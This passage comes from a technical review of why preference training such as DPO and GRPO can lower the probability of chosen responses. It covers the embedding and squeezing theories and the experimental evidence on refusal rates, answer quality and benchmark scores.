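Each coefficient $\alpha$ is the inner product of two prediction errors, like those in the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Setting every coefficient to one leaves sums of inner products over all pairs of hidden embeddings. Each sum equals the inner product of the summed embeddings, so the expression becomes $\langle S^+,S^-\rangle-\|S^+\|^2$, which is CHES. It has the same form as the condition of Yuan and colleagues, with summed hidden embeddings in place of gradients.

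The simplification in CHES discards information about how well the model predicts each token. If the same token appears in both responses with a probability of 0.99 and there is only one alternative, the coefficient is 0.0002, so the token barely matters in the theorem. CHES gives it as much weight as a token to which the model assigns a low probability.

The single-prompt experiments and the percentile experiment on full datasets support the theory's predictions. Razin and colleagues got similar single-prompt results with the IPO loss. These experiments do not test the assumption that hidden embeddings move freely. Changing a real network's weights to move one embedding moves others too, so the theory could correctly identify the pairs that lower both probabilities but describe the movement only roughly.

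### When the two responses are identical

Training on a pair of identical responses has no effect, because the two gradients are equal and cancel. The margin stays at 0, and the CHES score is 0. The damage from a single step must therefore shrink to zero as the two gradients become the same, so similarity alone does not cause the harm.

Close gradients do make the two responses move together, and the gradients' lengths decide which way. Suppose both point in the same direction and the chosen gradient has length 2:

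| Length of rejected gradient | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | +0.20 | +0.19 | 0.01 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.1 | −0.20 | −0.21 | 0.01 |

The steps in this table are smaller than those in the earlier example, but they widen the gap much less efficiently. In the last row, the chosen response loses 20 units of log-probability for every unit by which the gap grows, compared with a third of a unit in the earlier case with an inner product of 5. The margin of a nearly identical pair also stays near 0 for a long time, so DPO keeps giving the pair close to its full initial weight. Such a pair may therefore do little damage in one step but more over many, although the small-step formula becomes less reliable as the changes add up.

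Chen and colleagues express the same limit as a range. To raise or preserve the chosen response while lowering the rejected one, the ratio of the weight on the chosen response to the weight on the rejected one must lie between

$$\rho\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|}$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity. With lengths of 2 and 3, a cosine of 0.33 gives a range from 0.5 to 4.5, which includes DPO's ratio of 1. At a cosine of 0.83 the range is only 1.25 to 1.8, and DPO falls below it. As the cosine approaches 1, the range shrinks to a single point, and DPO is at that point only if the gradients are equally long.

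The rejected response can have a longer gradient than the chosen one for several reasons. A longer response adds more token gradients to the sum, which fits the finding that high-CHES pairs often have a longer rejected response. Less likely tokens also have larger prediction errors, so a less probable response tends to have a longer gradient. SFT on the chosen responses should widen the difference in gradient length by making those responses more probable. DPO may widen it further as it lowers the probability of the rejected response.

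### Other explanations for the fall

Some earlier explanations do not depend on how similar the two responses are. Tajwar and colleagues, for example, suggested that models may lack the capacity to raise the probability of all the chosen responses at once. Razin and colleagues argue against this with single-prompt experiments, in which an 8-billion-parameter model had only one pair of one-token answers to learn. Limited capacity can't explain a fall in probability in that setting, though it might still add to the problem in a large dataset.

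Tajwar and colleagues also attributed the drop to interactions between training pairs, and this explanation has more support. Razin and colleagues show that a second pair can lower the chosen token's probability for the first prompt in two ways. The pairs may contradict each other, so that the token chosen in one is rejected in the other. Compatible pairs can also interfere. Suppose "Yes" is the chosen answer to one prompt, while for another prompt "Sure" is chosen and "Maybe" rejected. If the model already gives "Sure" a higher probability than "Maybe" at the first prompt, training on the second pair tends to raise "Sure" there at the expense of "Yes". This requires the two prompts' hidden embeddings to have a positive inner product, as was true of all the Persona prompts that Razin and colleagues examined.

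The tweet experiment has many contradictory pairs, since "Positive" is the chosen response for a happy tweet and the rejected one for a sad tweet. These contradictions may be one reason a formula for isolated pairs failed to predict the fall in the chosen response's probability. They can't be the only reason, because the single-word format had the same contradictions and its chosen response still became more likely.

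Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of spillover in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. According to their theorem, a DPO step raises a response's probability if the response wins more of its comparisons than the current model predicts, so every response that always wins should become more likely. After a single step on one pair, the winner became more likely, the loser became less likely, and most other responses hardly changed. One response with a meaning close to the winner's also became more likely. But after one step on a whole batch of pairs, many of the winners became less likely.

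They attribute this to semantic correlation, meaning that an update for one response also affects responses with related meanings. The comparison is good evidence that pairs affect each other, but it varies the number of pairs, so the role of meaning is an interpretation. Spillover between pairs alone does not explain the percentile experiment, in which subsets of equal size gave opposite results.

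If spillover between pairs causes much of the fall in probability, removing the pairs with the most similar responses will only partly prevent it. A chosen response could still lose probability because of other pairs that look harmless when a developer scores each pair separately.

A further explanation says the fall is to be expected. In a 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues traced it to SFT on the chosen responses. Suppose SFT worked perfectly, so that the reference model produces responses with exactly the same frequencies as the chosen data. No other model can then give those responses a higher average log-probability:

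$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\le 0$$

The KL divergence on the right measures how far the new model has moved from the reference model, and it is never negative. DPO has to change the model to learn anything, so the average must fall.

The argument is sound under its assumption, and it is a good reason not to treat every small decline as damage. However, SFT never fits the data perfectly, and the inequality applies to the average over everything the reference model might write, so the probability of the chosen responses in a finite training set can still rise. Razin and colleagues also saw similar drops in base models that had no SFT, so SFT may make a fall more likely but isn't necessary for one.

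### The same coupling in reinforcement learning

Developers often train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that doesn't use fixed preference pairs. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and an automatic check rewards each answer, for instance with 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, every token in those two gets a weight of +1.73, and every token in the six wrong answers gets −0.58.

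*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025) shows that with such rewards, GRPO amounts to preference training between a group of correct answers and a group of wrong ones. Answers to the same question often share most of their steps because the same model writes them all. In one example, the task is to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong answer lists all the primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and gets 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the correct list of primes as strongly as the mistake.

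To measure the effect, Deng and colleagues took one GRPO step on a single question, recorded the change in the log-probability of its correct answers, and reset the model before the next question. They tested three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on maths questions that the model got right in some of eight attempts and wrong in others. The correct answers gained little probability on many questions and lost probability on some. Gains were smallest when the wrong answers were nearly right or had the right result in the wrong format. Removing the penalties on wrong answers often made the gains several times larger.

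The embedding theory also helped predict which questions had the worst changes. Deng and colleagues extended Razin and colleagues' theorem to groups and used it to rank questions. For one model, the ten highest-ranked questions included five of the ten with the worst measured changes. For another model, they included six. A random ranking would include about two. Removing the penalty only from the tokens that the theory identified as harmful helped more than removing it from the same number of random tokens.

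Penalties on wrong answers are still useful overall. For some questions, the correct answers gained less probability without them. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without penalties averaged 39.8% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. Reducing the penalty only on the harmful tokens raised the average to 41.9%.

Other work suggests that the overlap is common. *EP-GRPO* (2026) had a language model judge individual steps in solutions to 500 problems from the MATH dataset, without knowing whether the final answers were right. In solutions with wrong final answers, 51.5% of the steps were correct, and GRPO penalised them all. *DaGRPO* (2025) points out that a step appearing in both a correct and a wrong solution receives opposing updates, which can cancel what the model would have learned from it.

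*BPPO* (2026) reports that two correct answers to the same question had similar gradients, as did two wrong ones, but that the similarity between a correct and a wrong answer was low and negative. This is evidence against entanglement only if the gradients are those of the log-probabilities themselves. GRPO multiplies the gradient of a wrong answer by a negative weight. If the comparison used these weighted gradients, a negative similarity would mean that the underlying gradients point in similar directions, as the theory of entanglement predicts.

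The coupling can also build up over a long training run. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine. In one run, the likelihood of correct responses stagnated and then fell slowly from about step 60 to step 120, even as the reward rose. After that, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large, and training collapsed.

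The first action in these responses is usually a search query. By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response, so GRPO was penalising many good searches. The first action's likelihood also fell faster than the second's. Deng and colleagues describe a spiral in which less likely responses have larger prediction errors, which strengthen the next penalties and make the responses even less likely.

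The timing alone does not prove that falling likelihood caused the collapse, and unfamiliar text from the search engine also lowered the likelihood of later actions. An intervention gives stronger evidence. When Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applied only when an action became less likely, training remained stable. Average scores on seven question-answering benchmarks showed relative gains over ordinary GRPO of 37% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 45% for a 3-billion-parameter model.

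## Where the lost probability goes

Users almost never see a chosen response word for word, because any particular long response is extremely unlikely even before training. The effect of a fall in its probability therefore depends mainly on which responses become more likely instead. The displacement is benign if "I can't help with breaking into a home" loses probability to "I can't help with burglary", since the model still refuses, but catastrophic if it loses probability to instructions for breaking in.

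When training makes both responses in a pair less likely, at least one other response must become more likely. One theory uses the geometry of the model's embeddings to predict which responses gain probability, and it implies that pairs of similar responses are the dangerous ones. Another theory predicts that the probability goes to whatever was already most likely, which implies that the danger comes from rejected responses the model would hardly ever write.

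### Which tokens gain

Razin and colleagues derive the winners for a pair of one-token responses. Under their simplified theory, the log-probability of any third token $z$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(z\mid x)=a\Big(\big\langle W_z,\;W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\big\rangle+c\Big)$$

where $a$ is positive and both $a$ and $c$ are the same for every $z$. As in the earlier three-token example, a token gains more the further it lies along the difference between the chosen and rejected unembeddings.

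Subtracting one unembedding from the other removes whatever the two words have in common. Suppose unembeddings had only two entries, the first for agreement and the second for emphasis. The last two columns give each token's inner product with the difference:

| Token | Unembedding | Training prefers "No" over "Never" | Training prefers "Yes" over "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | (−3, 3) | −6 | −21 |
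| No | (−3, 1) | −2 | −19 |
| Yes | (3, 0) | 0 | 18 |
| yes | (4, 0) | 0 | 24 |

"No" and "Never" express the same disagreement, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the difference (0, −2) reflects only reduced emphasis. "Yes" is less emphatic than either word, so it gains probability relative to both. For the pair "Yes" and "No", the difference is (6, −1), which is mostly agreement, so the lower-case "yes" gains most. The table leaves out the additional effect on the chosen and rejected tokens when training changes their own unembeddings.

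Razin and colleagues split each difference in real models into a part along the chosen token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer for all six combinations of model and word pair they measured. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, its length was 3.14, compared with 0.16 for the other part. They give this as the reason probability can go to unrelated or opposite words.

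However, the lengths alone do not predict the outcome. In Llama-3-8B, the right-angled part was relatively longer for "Yes" over "No" (0.71 against 0.49) than for "Sure" over "Yes" (0.71 against 0.67), but only the second pair shifted probability to words with the wrong meaning. A direction at right angles to the chosen token could point toward tokens with any meaning, so the prediction depends on which tokens lie along it.

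### Experiments with "Yes", "No" and "Never"

The single-prompt experiments on Persona show where the probability went. Each run had 100 DPO steps on one prompt. The falls below are the largest between any two steps, averaged over up to ten prompts:

| Model | Chosen / rejected | Fall in the chosen token | Notable gains, same meaning | Notable gains, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of "Yes" | none |
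| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | variants of "No" | "Yes" and its variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of "Yes" | none |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "Yes" | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The variants are the same word in lower case or with a space in front, which a model treats as separate tokens. Llama-3-8B had the largest fall in probability, with a pair of opposites, but its answer hardly changed because two lower-case forms of "yes" had gained 0.69 and 0.26 in probability by step 100.

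When the chosen and rejected words are opposites, the lost probability seems to stay among synonyms of the chosen word, but some of it can go to words with the opposite meaning when the two are similar.

The evidence for the second half of that lesson comes mainly from OLMo-1B. In all eight of its usable runs with "No" and "Never", "Yes" was among the three tokens that had gained the most probability by step 5, with an average gain of 0.40. In Gemma-2B, "yes" was among the top three in two of ten runs and "Yeah" in one. In Llama-3-8B, "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were each among the top three in one of five usable runs.

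Even in OLMo-1B, the wrong answer, "Yes", had left the top three by step 25, and a lower-case "no" had gained 0.90 on average. The early steps may still be more realistic, since developers usually show a model each pair only a few times. With the IPO loss, "Yes" was still the largest gainer at step 25.

The preceding SFT also affects where the probability goes. When Razin and colleagues skipped SFT, all the notable gains in OLMo-1B and Llama-3-8B went to words with the right meaning. Gemma-2B was again the exception. "Yes" gained probability when the model was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", and "Something" gained when it was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", so a pair of opposites can also shift probability to an irrelevant word.

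### When both responses are refusals

For longer responses, the theory no longer describes in simple terms what gains probability. Razin and colleagues therefore studied refusals, because a judge model can classify every response as a refusal or not. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more.

The model being trained wrote two responses to each SORRY-Bench prompt, which makes the pairs on-policy. If one response refused and the other complied, the refusal was used as the chosen response. If both refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one, though picking at random gave similar results. Over 70% of the prompts produced two refusals.

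After one pass over about 370 pairs, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. As mentioned above, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops were similar on prompts outside the training set. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by an average of 48.1 in Llama and 59.2 in Gemma. One prompt asked for an email that would draw retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama originally wrote two refusals, beginning "I cannot write" and "I can't help you", but after training it wrote the email.

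This is the clearest case of catastrophic displacement. It resembles the result for "No" and "Never", because preferring one refusal over another teaches the model little about refusing. The resemblance is limited, though, because refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained separately on the pairs in which both responses complied. If probability simply moved to the opposite of the chosen response, refusals should have become more common.

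Further training could weaken refusals for reasons other than similarity between the paired responses, since earlier studies found that even SFT on harmless data can do so. But DPO on human-labelled pairs, each with a clear refusal as chosen and a compliant answer as rejected, made the chosen responses more likely and did not reduce refusals. This comparison favours similarity as the cause, although the runs on human-labelled pairs used a learning rate five times lower.

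A fall in the probability of the chosen responses does not by itself cause the harm. When Razin and colleagues trained the Gemma model on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised CHES scores, the chosen responses still lost 45.7 in log-probability, yet the model refused more often than before training. They note that DPO usually improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting.

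### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) tracked many responses to each training prompt, including ones similar to the chosen and rejected responses, and found that none became more likely during DPO. Their explanation starts with what happens when training lowers the probability of a single token.

A model turns its token scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Suppose training pushes down token $r$ with strength $s$, and only the last layer can change. The scores then change by

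$$\Delta z_r=-s\,(1-p_r),\qquad \Delta z_i=+s\,p_i\quad\text{for every other token } i$$

where $p_i$ is the current probability of token $i$. Every other score rises in proportion to the token's probability, so the most likely token gets the largest boost. With four tokens and $s=1$:

| Token | Before | Push down D | Push down A | Push down D, push up C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
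| B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Pushing down the unlikely token D frees less than 0.04 of probability, but A gains 0.08. The rest comes from B and C, which training didn't target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. If training instead pushes down the most likely token, A, the other three all gain probability.

For this simple model, they prove that the rejected token always loses probability and the most likely other token always gains it. They also find that squeezing tends to be stronger when the distribution is already concentrated on a few tokens and when the rejected token is less likely. SFT concentrates the distribution, which fits their finding that the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fall more steeply in DPO after longer SFT.

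DPO also pushes the chosen response up. If C is the chosen token, the two pushes cancel for A and B, as the last column of the table shows. Their scores don't change, and they lose probability only because C gains. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) acknowledges this problem and credits Razin and colleagues with objecting that a one-step analysis of squeezing is insufficient.

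Ren replies that the pushes cancel only while the two responses have the same preceding text. For example, "I think" and "I don't believe" follow the same prompt, so the pushes cancel at the first token, but they cancel less as the texts diverge. Squeezing can then build up over a long response.

He tested this in a simulation with 16 tokens, where each token depends only on the one before it. Training on random chosen sequences alone flattened the model's distributions. Adding equally long rejected sequences made the distributions more concentrated, even though the upward and downward pushes were equally strong. The simulation supports the argument about accumulation, but its sequences were random and its embeddings fixed, so it gives little indication of how strong the effect is in a language model.

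Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the effect in Pythia-410M, a small language model, on a dataset of human preferences. Under ordinary DPO, log-probability fell by 11.90 for chosen responses, 26.35 for rejected ones and 27.55 for unrelated ones, while it rose by 5.85 for the most likely output. The labels "benign" and "catastrophic" displacement fit this outcome poorly. Whether the most likely output is a good answer depends on the model before training, but the loss of so many alternatives reduces variety either way.

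Later work mostly agrees that squeezing is worst when the model already disfavours the rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, reports the problem in pairs with an "easy negative", a rejected response that the model already separates well from the chosen one. The loss for such a pair is small, but the downward push on the rejected response can still be large. Mouiche and Bahi likewise find that this push turns destructive once the rejected response is very unlikely, and that weakening it then stops the chosen response's probability from falling. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences and to reinforcement learning, where penalising an improbable sequence concentrates probability on the most probable one.

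*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, where pushing a response's probability down makes the model's prediction errors grow fastest. The paper also uses "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as synonyms, but squeezing is only one explanation of likelihood displacement, with its own prediction about where the lost probability goes.

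### Dispersion to unseen responses

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue instead that as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, DPO loses its ability to raise the chosen response's probability, and probability spreads at random to responses that appear in no pair.

The argument compares the slopes of the loss with respect to the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The slope for the rejected response grows without limit as its probability shrinks. But the two slopes are always equal in size with respect to log-probabilities, so the imbalance is partly a matter of units, and the loss alone does not determine how far each response's probability moves.

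One experiment illustrates dispersion with a small network that chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four of the responses serve as chosen, four serve as rejected, and two appear in no pair. The chosen responses gained probability early in training but later lost it along with the rejected ones. The two unseen responses then had to gain, because there were no others. The experiment shows that chosen responses can lose probability, but not that the lost probability scatters at random among the many responses available to a language model.

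Its more useful result concerns the starting probabilities, which Yan and colleagues set to 0.12 to imitate on-policy responses and 0.02 to imitate off-policy responses from people or other models. When both the chosen and rejected responses started at 0.12, the best response peaked at about 0.6 and little probability went to the unseen responses.

They then tried the same four combinations on real models, using problems from the MATH dataset. The on-policy responses were the best and worst of eight attempts by the model itself. The off-policy ones were the dataset's own solutions (as chosen) and answers from Qwen1.5-7B, an older model (as rejected). The figures are the shares of answers that received full marks from GPT-4, averaged over two maths tests:

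| Chosen response | Rejected response | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The smaller model's results fit the squeezing account well, since it got worse only when the rejected responses came from elsewhere. The larger model's results do not, because training on fully off-policy pairs gave its second-best result. The rejected responses also differed in quality, not just in probability, so even the smaller model's result could have another explanation.

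### Similar pairs or easy pairs

The two theories disagree about which pairs a developer should worry about:

| | Embedding theory | Squeezing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous pairs | Similar hidden embeddings (high CHES) | Rejected response already very unlikely |
| What gains | Tokens aligned with the difference in unembeddings | The most likely output |
| On-policy pairs | Dangerous if the responses are alike | Relatively safe |
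| Clearly different responses | Relatively safe | Dangerous if the rejected one is unlikely |

The one-token experiments favour the embedding theory. Both responses follow the same prompt, so squeezing should cancel if the hidden embedding stays fixed, but the chosen tokens still lost probability. The refusal experiment also favours this theory. The model had written the rejected responses itself, so they were not especially unlikely at the start. Llama refused 74.4% of the time, so the most likely output for most prompts was presumably a refusal, and squeezing alone should have produced more refusals.

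The refusal experiment does not rule out squeezing, because a rejected response that is likely at first can become very unlikely during training. Razin and colleagues used the highest learning rate at which training remained stable, which would speed up this decline. Both mechanisms could operate in the same run. Similarity would matter from the first step, and squeezing would take over once the rejected responses had lost most of their probability.

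The measurements on Pythia-410M favour squeezing, at least for ordinary preference data, because the embedding theory gives no particular reason for the most likely output to gain probability while nearly everything else falls. Weakening the downward push on very unlikely rejected responses would still help under either theory, because it also reduces any spillover to the chosen response.

In the percentile experiment, only pairs with high CHES scores had large falls in probability, which supports similarity as the cause but doesn't rule out squeezing. Those pairs often have long rejected responses, and squeezing also predicts more damage from them because each additional token adds another downward push. A cleaner test would sort pairs by both CHES score and the average per-token probability of the rejected response, match the groups for length, and train on each group separately. The embedding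 theory predicts a fall in the high-CHES groups even where the rejected response is likely, while squeezing predicts one in the low-CHES groups where the rejected response is unlikely.

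## Evidence on answer quality and general capabilities

Several experiments show that DPO on close or difficult pairs leads to answers that judges like less. There is less evidence on general capabilities, the results are more mixed, and no experiment isolates the effect of closeness. The drop in refusals described earlier is not a measure of answer quality or general capabilities.

### Judged quality

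Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap and drew 5,000 random pairs from each. They trained LLaMA-3-8B with DPO on each sample separately. Both the ordinary and the length-controlled win rates were highest with the widest gaps and lowest with the narrowest. With narrow gaps, the training loss also fell more slowly and the implicit reward margin stayed smaller.

The samples were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. But the gap isn't the only remaining explanation, because narrow-gap pairs are more likely to have wrong labels and wide-gap pairs probably have better chosen responses. On a scale of 1 to 10, a gap of 7 requires a chosen response rated at least 8, while a gap of 0.5 can occur almost anywhere. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and that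 once the two responses differ enough, making the rejected one worse adds little.

Pang and colleagues also trained on 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same high rating, and on 2,000 in which both had the same low rating:

| Model | Win rate | Before DPO | Both rated high | Both rated low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Ordinary | 10.19% | 6.34% | 7.58% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Length-controlled | 3.73% | 2.68% | 2.88% |
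| Mistral-7B | Ordinary | 1.24% | 2.42% | 1.93% |
| Mistral-7B | Length-controlled | 2.39% | 4.20% | 3.27% |

The slight benefit reported from high ratings appears only in Mistral. Results differ more between the models than between the two kinds of pair. LLaMA's ordinary win rate fell by 2.6 to 3.9 points from its score before DPO, which had a standard error of about 1 point, while Mistral's scores rose slightly. Pairs with no rating gap therefore don't lower judged quality in every model.

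Gao and colleagues sorted pairs by difficulty instead, using the validation loss. They trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the pairs in random order, on the pairs sorted from easy to difficult, and on the easier pairs alone. A reward model compared the models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on the AlpacaEval prompts. On UltraFeedback, adding the difficult pairs cut the win rate by 9.4% across the four models. This figure is probably in percentage points, like the other win-rate gains in the paper.

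Training on the easier pairs gave similar results whether they were sorted or shuffled, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs, not from the order. Gao and colleagues also tested whether an abrupt change in the training data was harming the model. Mixing random pairs into every batch did not help, and neither did raising or lowering the learning rate.

They conclude that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. In a test with three sizes of Qwen-2.5, the best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. These percentages are rough because they are the peaks of curves fitted to ten runs per model. Still, they suggest that the same pair can harm a small model and help a larger one. If so, no fixed property of the pair, such as its rating gap, can determine by itself whether training on it helps.

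This is good evidence that some pairs lower judged quality, but difficult pairs are not necessarily near-indistinguishable. The win rate in this experiment is also not corrected for length, and Gao and colleagues note that their models tend to write longer answers after training on the easier pairs.

### Benchmark scores before and after DPO

Pang and colleagues also ran six tests with checkable answers. Besides MMLU and GSM8K, these were TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), ARC-Challenge (science exam questions) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The table shows scores after SFT, after DPO on all of UltraFeedback, and after DPO on only the easier half by validation loss. The last row for each model is MixDPO, the paper's own method, which uses an SFT loss for pairs with a rating gap below 0.5:

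| Model and training | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag | ARC | WinoGrande | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, SFT | 63.78 | 47.50 | 45.24 | 61.30 | 56.16 | 76.18 | 58.4 |
| DPO, all pairs | 63.37 | 52.50 | 53.46 | 64.78 | 61.67 | 77.05 | 62.1 |
| DPO, easier half | 63.95 | 52.50 | 53.94 | 64.76 | 61.50 | 76.10 | 62.1 |
| MixDPO | 63.20 | 54.00 | 55.49 | 64.78 | 61.58 | 77.45 | 62.8 |
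| Mistral-7B, SFT | 59.77 | 38.50 | 42.86 | 61.91 | 54.95 | 76.89 | 55.8 |
| DPO, all pairs | 57.57 | 30.50 | 53.14 | 64.34 | 57.19 | 78.33 | 56.8 |
| DPO, easier half | 59.08 | 28.50 | 45.97 | 65.12 | 60.38 | 77.37 | 56.1 |
| MixDPO | 59.73 | 38.50 | 52.07 | 65.78 | 60.21 | 77.77 | 59.0 |

DPO on all pairs, including close ones, raised the average score for both models. But Mistral's GSM8K score fell by 8 points, while LLaMA's rose by 5.

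All 14 GSM8K scores in the paper, including those for the three other training methods, are whole or half points. This suggests a test of 200 questions, each worth 0.5 points. The full GSM8K test set has 1,319 questions, and no number of correct answers out of 1,319 gives exactly 47.50%. With 400 questions, quarter points would be possible, so at least one of the 14 scores would probably end in .25 or .75.

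On 200 questions, a score near 38% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. If each model's two scores were independent, Mistral's fall of 8 points would have a standard error of 4.7 and a 95% interval from −17 to +1. LLaMA's rise of 5 points would have a standard error of 5.0, so it could easily be due to chance.

Both Mistral models answered the same 200 questions, which usually makes a comparison more precise. The number of correct answers fell by 16, from 77 to 61. This drop would be statistically significant if one model was right and the other wrong on no more than 66 questions, but the paper doesn't give results for individual questions. DPO on all pairs and DPO on the easier half differ by only four correct answers.

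Gao and colleagues' GSM8K scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,319, so they evidently used the full test:

| Model | SFT | DPO, all pairs | DPO, easier half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.71 | 30.40 | 14.48 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 50.57 | 54.81 | 48.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.43 | 82.79 | 80.44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.93 | 44.43 | 43.67 |

Mistral's maths score fell 10 points after DPO, clearly a real drop given the standard error of about 1.9 points on the difference. The other three models' scores rose. Leaving out the difficult half of the preference pairs did not protect maths performance in any of the four models, and it clearly lowered the scores of Mistral and LLaMA.

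Gao and colleagues give two reasons for Mistral's very low score. Maths questions are often among the difficult pairs, so filtering removes much of the maths from the training data. The filtered model also often reached the right answer but wrote it conversationally, without the marker that the scorer requires. Training on the easiest 60% instead of 50% raised the score to 28.58. Formatting could also explain part of the earlier fall from 40.71 to 30.40, but checking this would require rescoring the answers.

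The MMLU results support the claim more strongly. In Pang and colleagues' table, Mistral lost 2.2 points after DPO on all pairs, and filtering recovered 1.5 of them. In Gao and colleagues' table, it lost 2.4 points, and filtering recovered 2.0. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so the standard error of a difference between two scores is only about 0.6 points. The other three models' MMLU scores changed by less than half a point after DPO.

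The MixDPO result also supports the claim. Mistral kept its GSM8K score of 38.5 when MixDPO excluded the pairs with the narrowest gaps from the DPO loss. But the SFT stage alone could have restored the skill or the answer format. Mistral also scored 39.0 after training on UltraFeedback with KTO, a preference loss that treats each response as good or bad on its own, so training on this dataset doesn't always lower the score.

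Neither table provides the controlled comparison needed to support the fourth premise. Pang and colleagues took their DPO models from another project's release and trained the MixDPO models themselves, so the two sets of models may differ in learning rate and other settings as well as in how close pairs were treated. Filtering by validation loss also changes the subject matter of the data, the number of training steps and the share of wrong labels.

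### Capability loss with pairs that are easy to tell apart

Yuan's November 2026 study of company filings tests whether a model can lose capabilities when its training pairs are easy to tell apart. In 378 of the 549 training pairs, the chosen response is a long, detailed answer, and the rejected one is a shorter version from which GPT-4o-mini removed the numbers and dates. The other 171 pairs, mentioned earlier, differ only in the name of a tool. The model easily learned to rank the chosen response above the rejected one in both kinds of pair, and its average margin on held-out pairs was almost as large as on the training pairs.

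Yuan fixed the analysis before running six of the eight random seeds. Each task had 160 test items. A task counted as preserved only if both 90% confidence intervals for its change, one calculated across seeds and the other across items, lay within 5 points of zero. At least seven of the eight seeds also had to stay within that range individually.

| Task | Before | After | Change | 90% interval across seeds |
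|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 |
| Writing tool calls in JSON | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 |
| Routing requests | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 |

Extraction passed. The JSON task narrowly failed because its interval across items reached −5.31. Routing, the sorting task mentioned earlier, failed on every seed.

A large capability loss therefore doesn't require pairs of similar quality. The study doesn't fully rule out similar wording as a cause, because nearly a third of the pairs are tool-name swaps. But if those swaps had caused the loss, the JSON task should have declined the most, since it tests the same skill. It declined far less than routing, and only 7 of its 45 lost answers across all seeds had the wrong tool name. Most of the others had the wrong company ticker.

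The model also lost the skill without likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of the chosen responses. The log-probability of those responses hardly changed during training, and at least 96% of the margin came from rejected responses becoming less likely. Yuan attributes this stability to the added SFT term.

Changes in the probability of correct test answers were a poor guide to changes in accuracy. The average log-probability per token of correct answers fell by 0.15 for extraction, 1.04 for JSON and 1.47 for routing. Routing's fall was 1.4 times as large as JSON's, but its accuracy loss was more than eight times as large. The model always wrote its most likely next token in these tests, so a correct token could lose much of its probability without changing the answer, as long as no other token became more likely than it.

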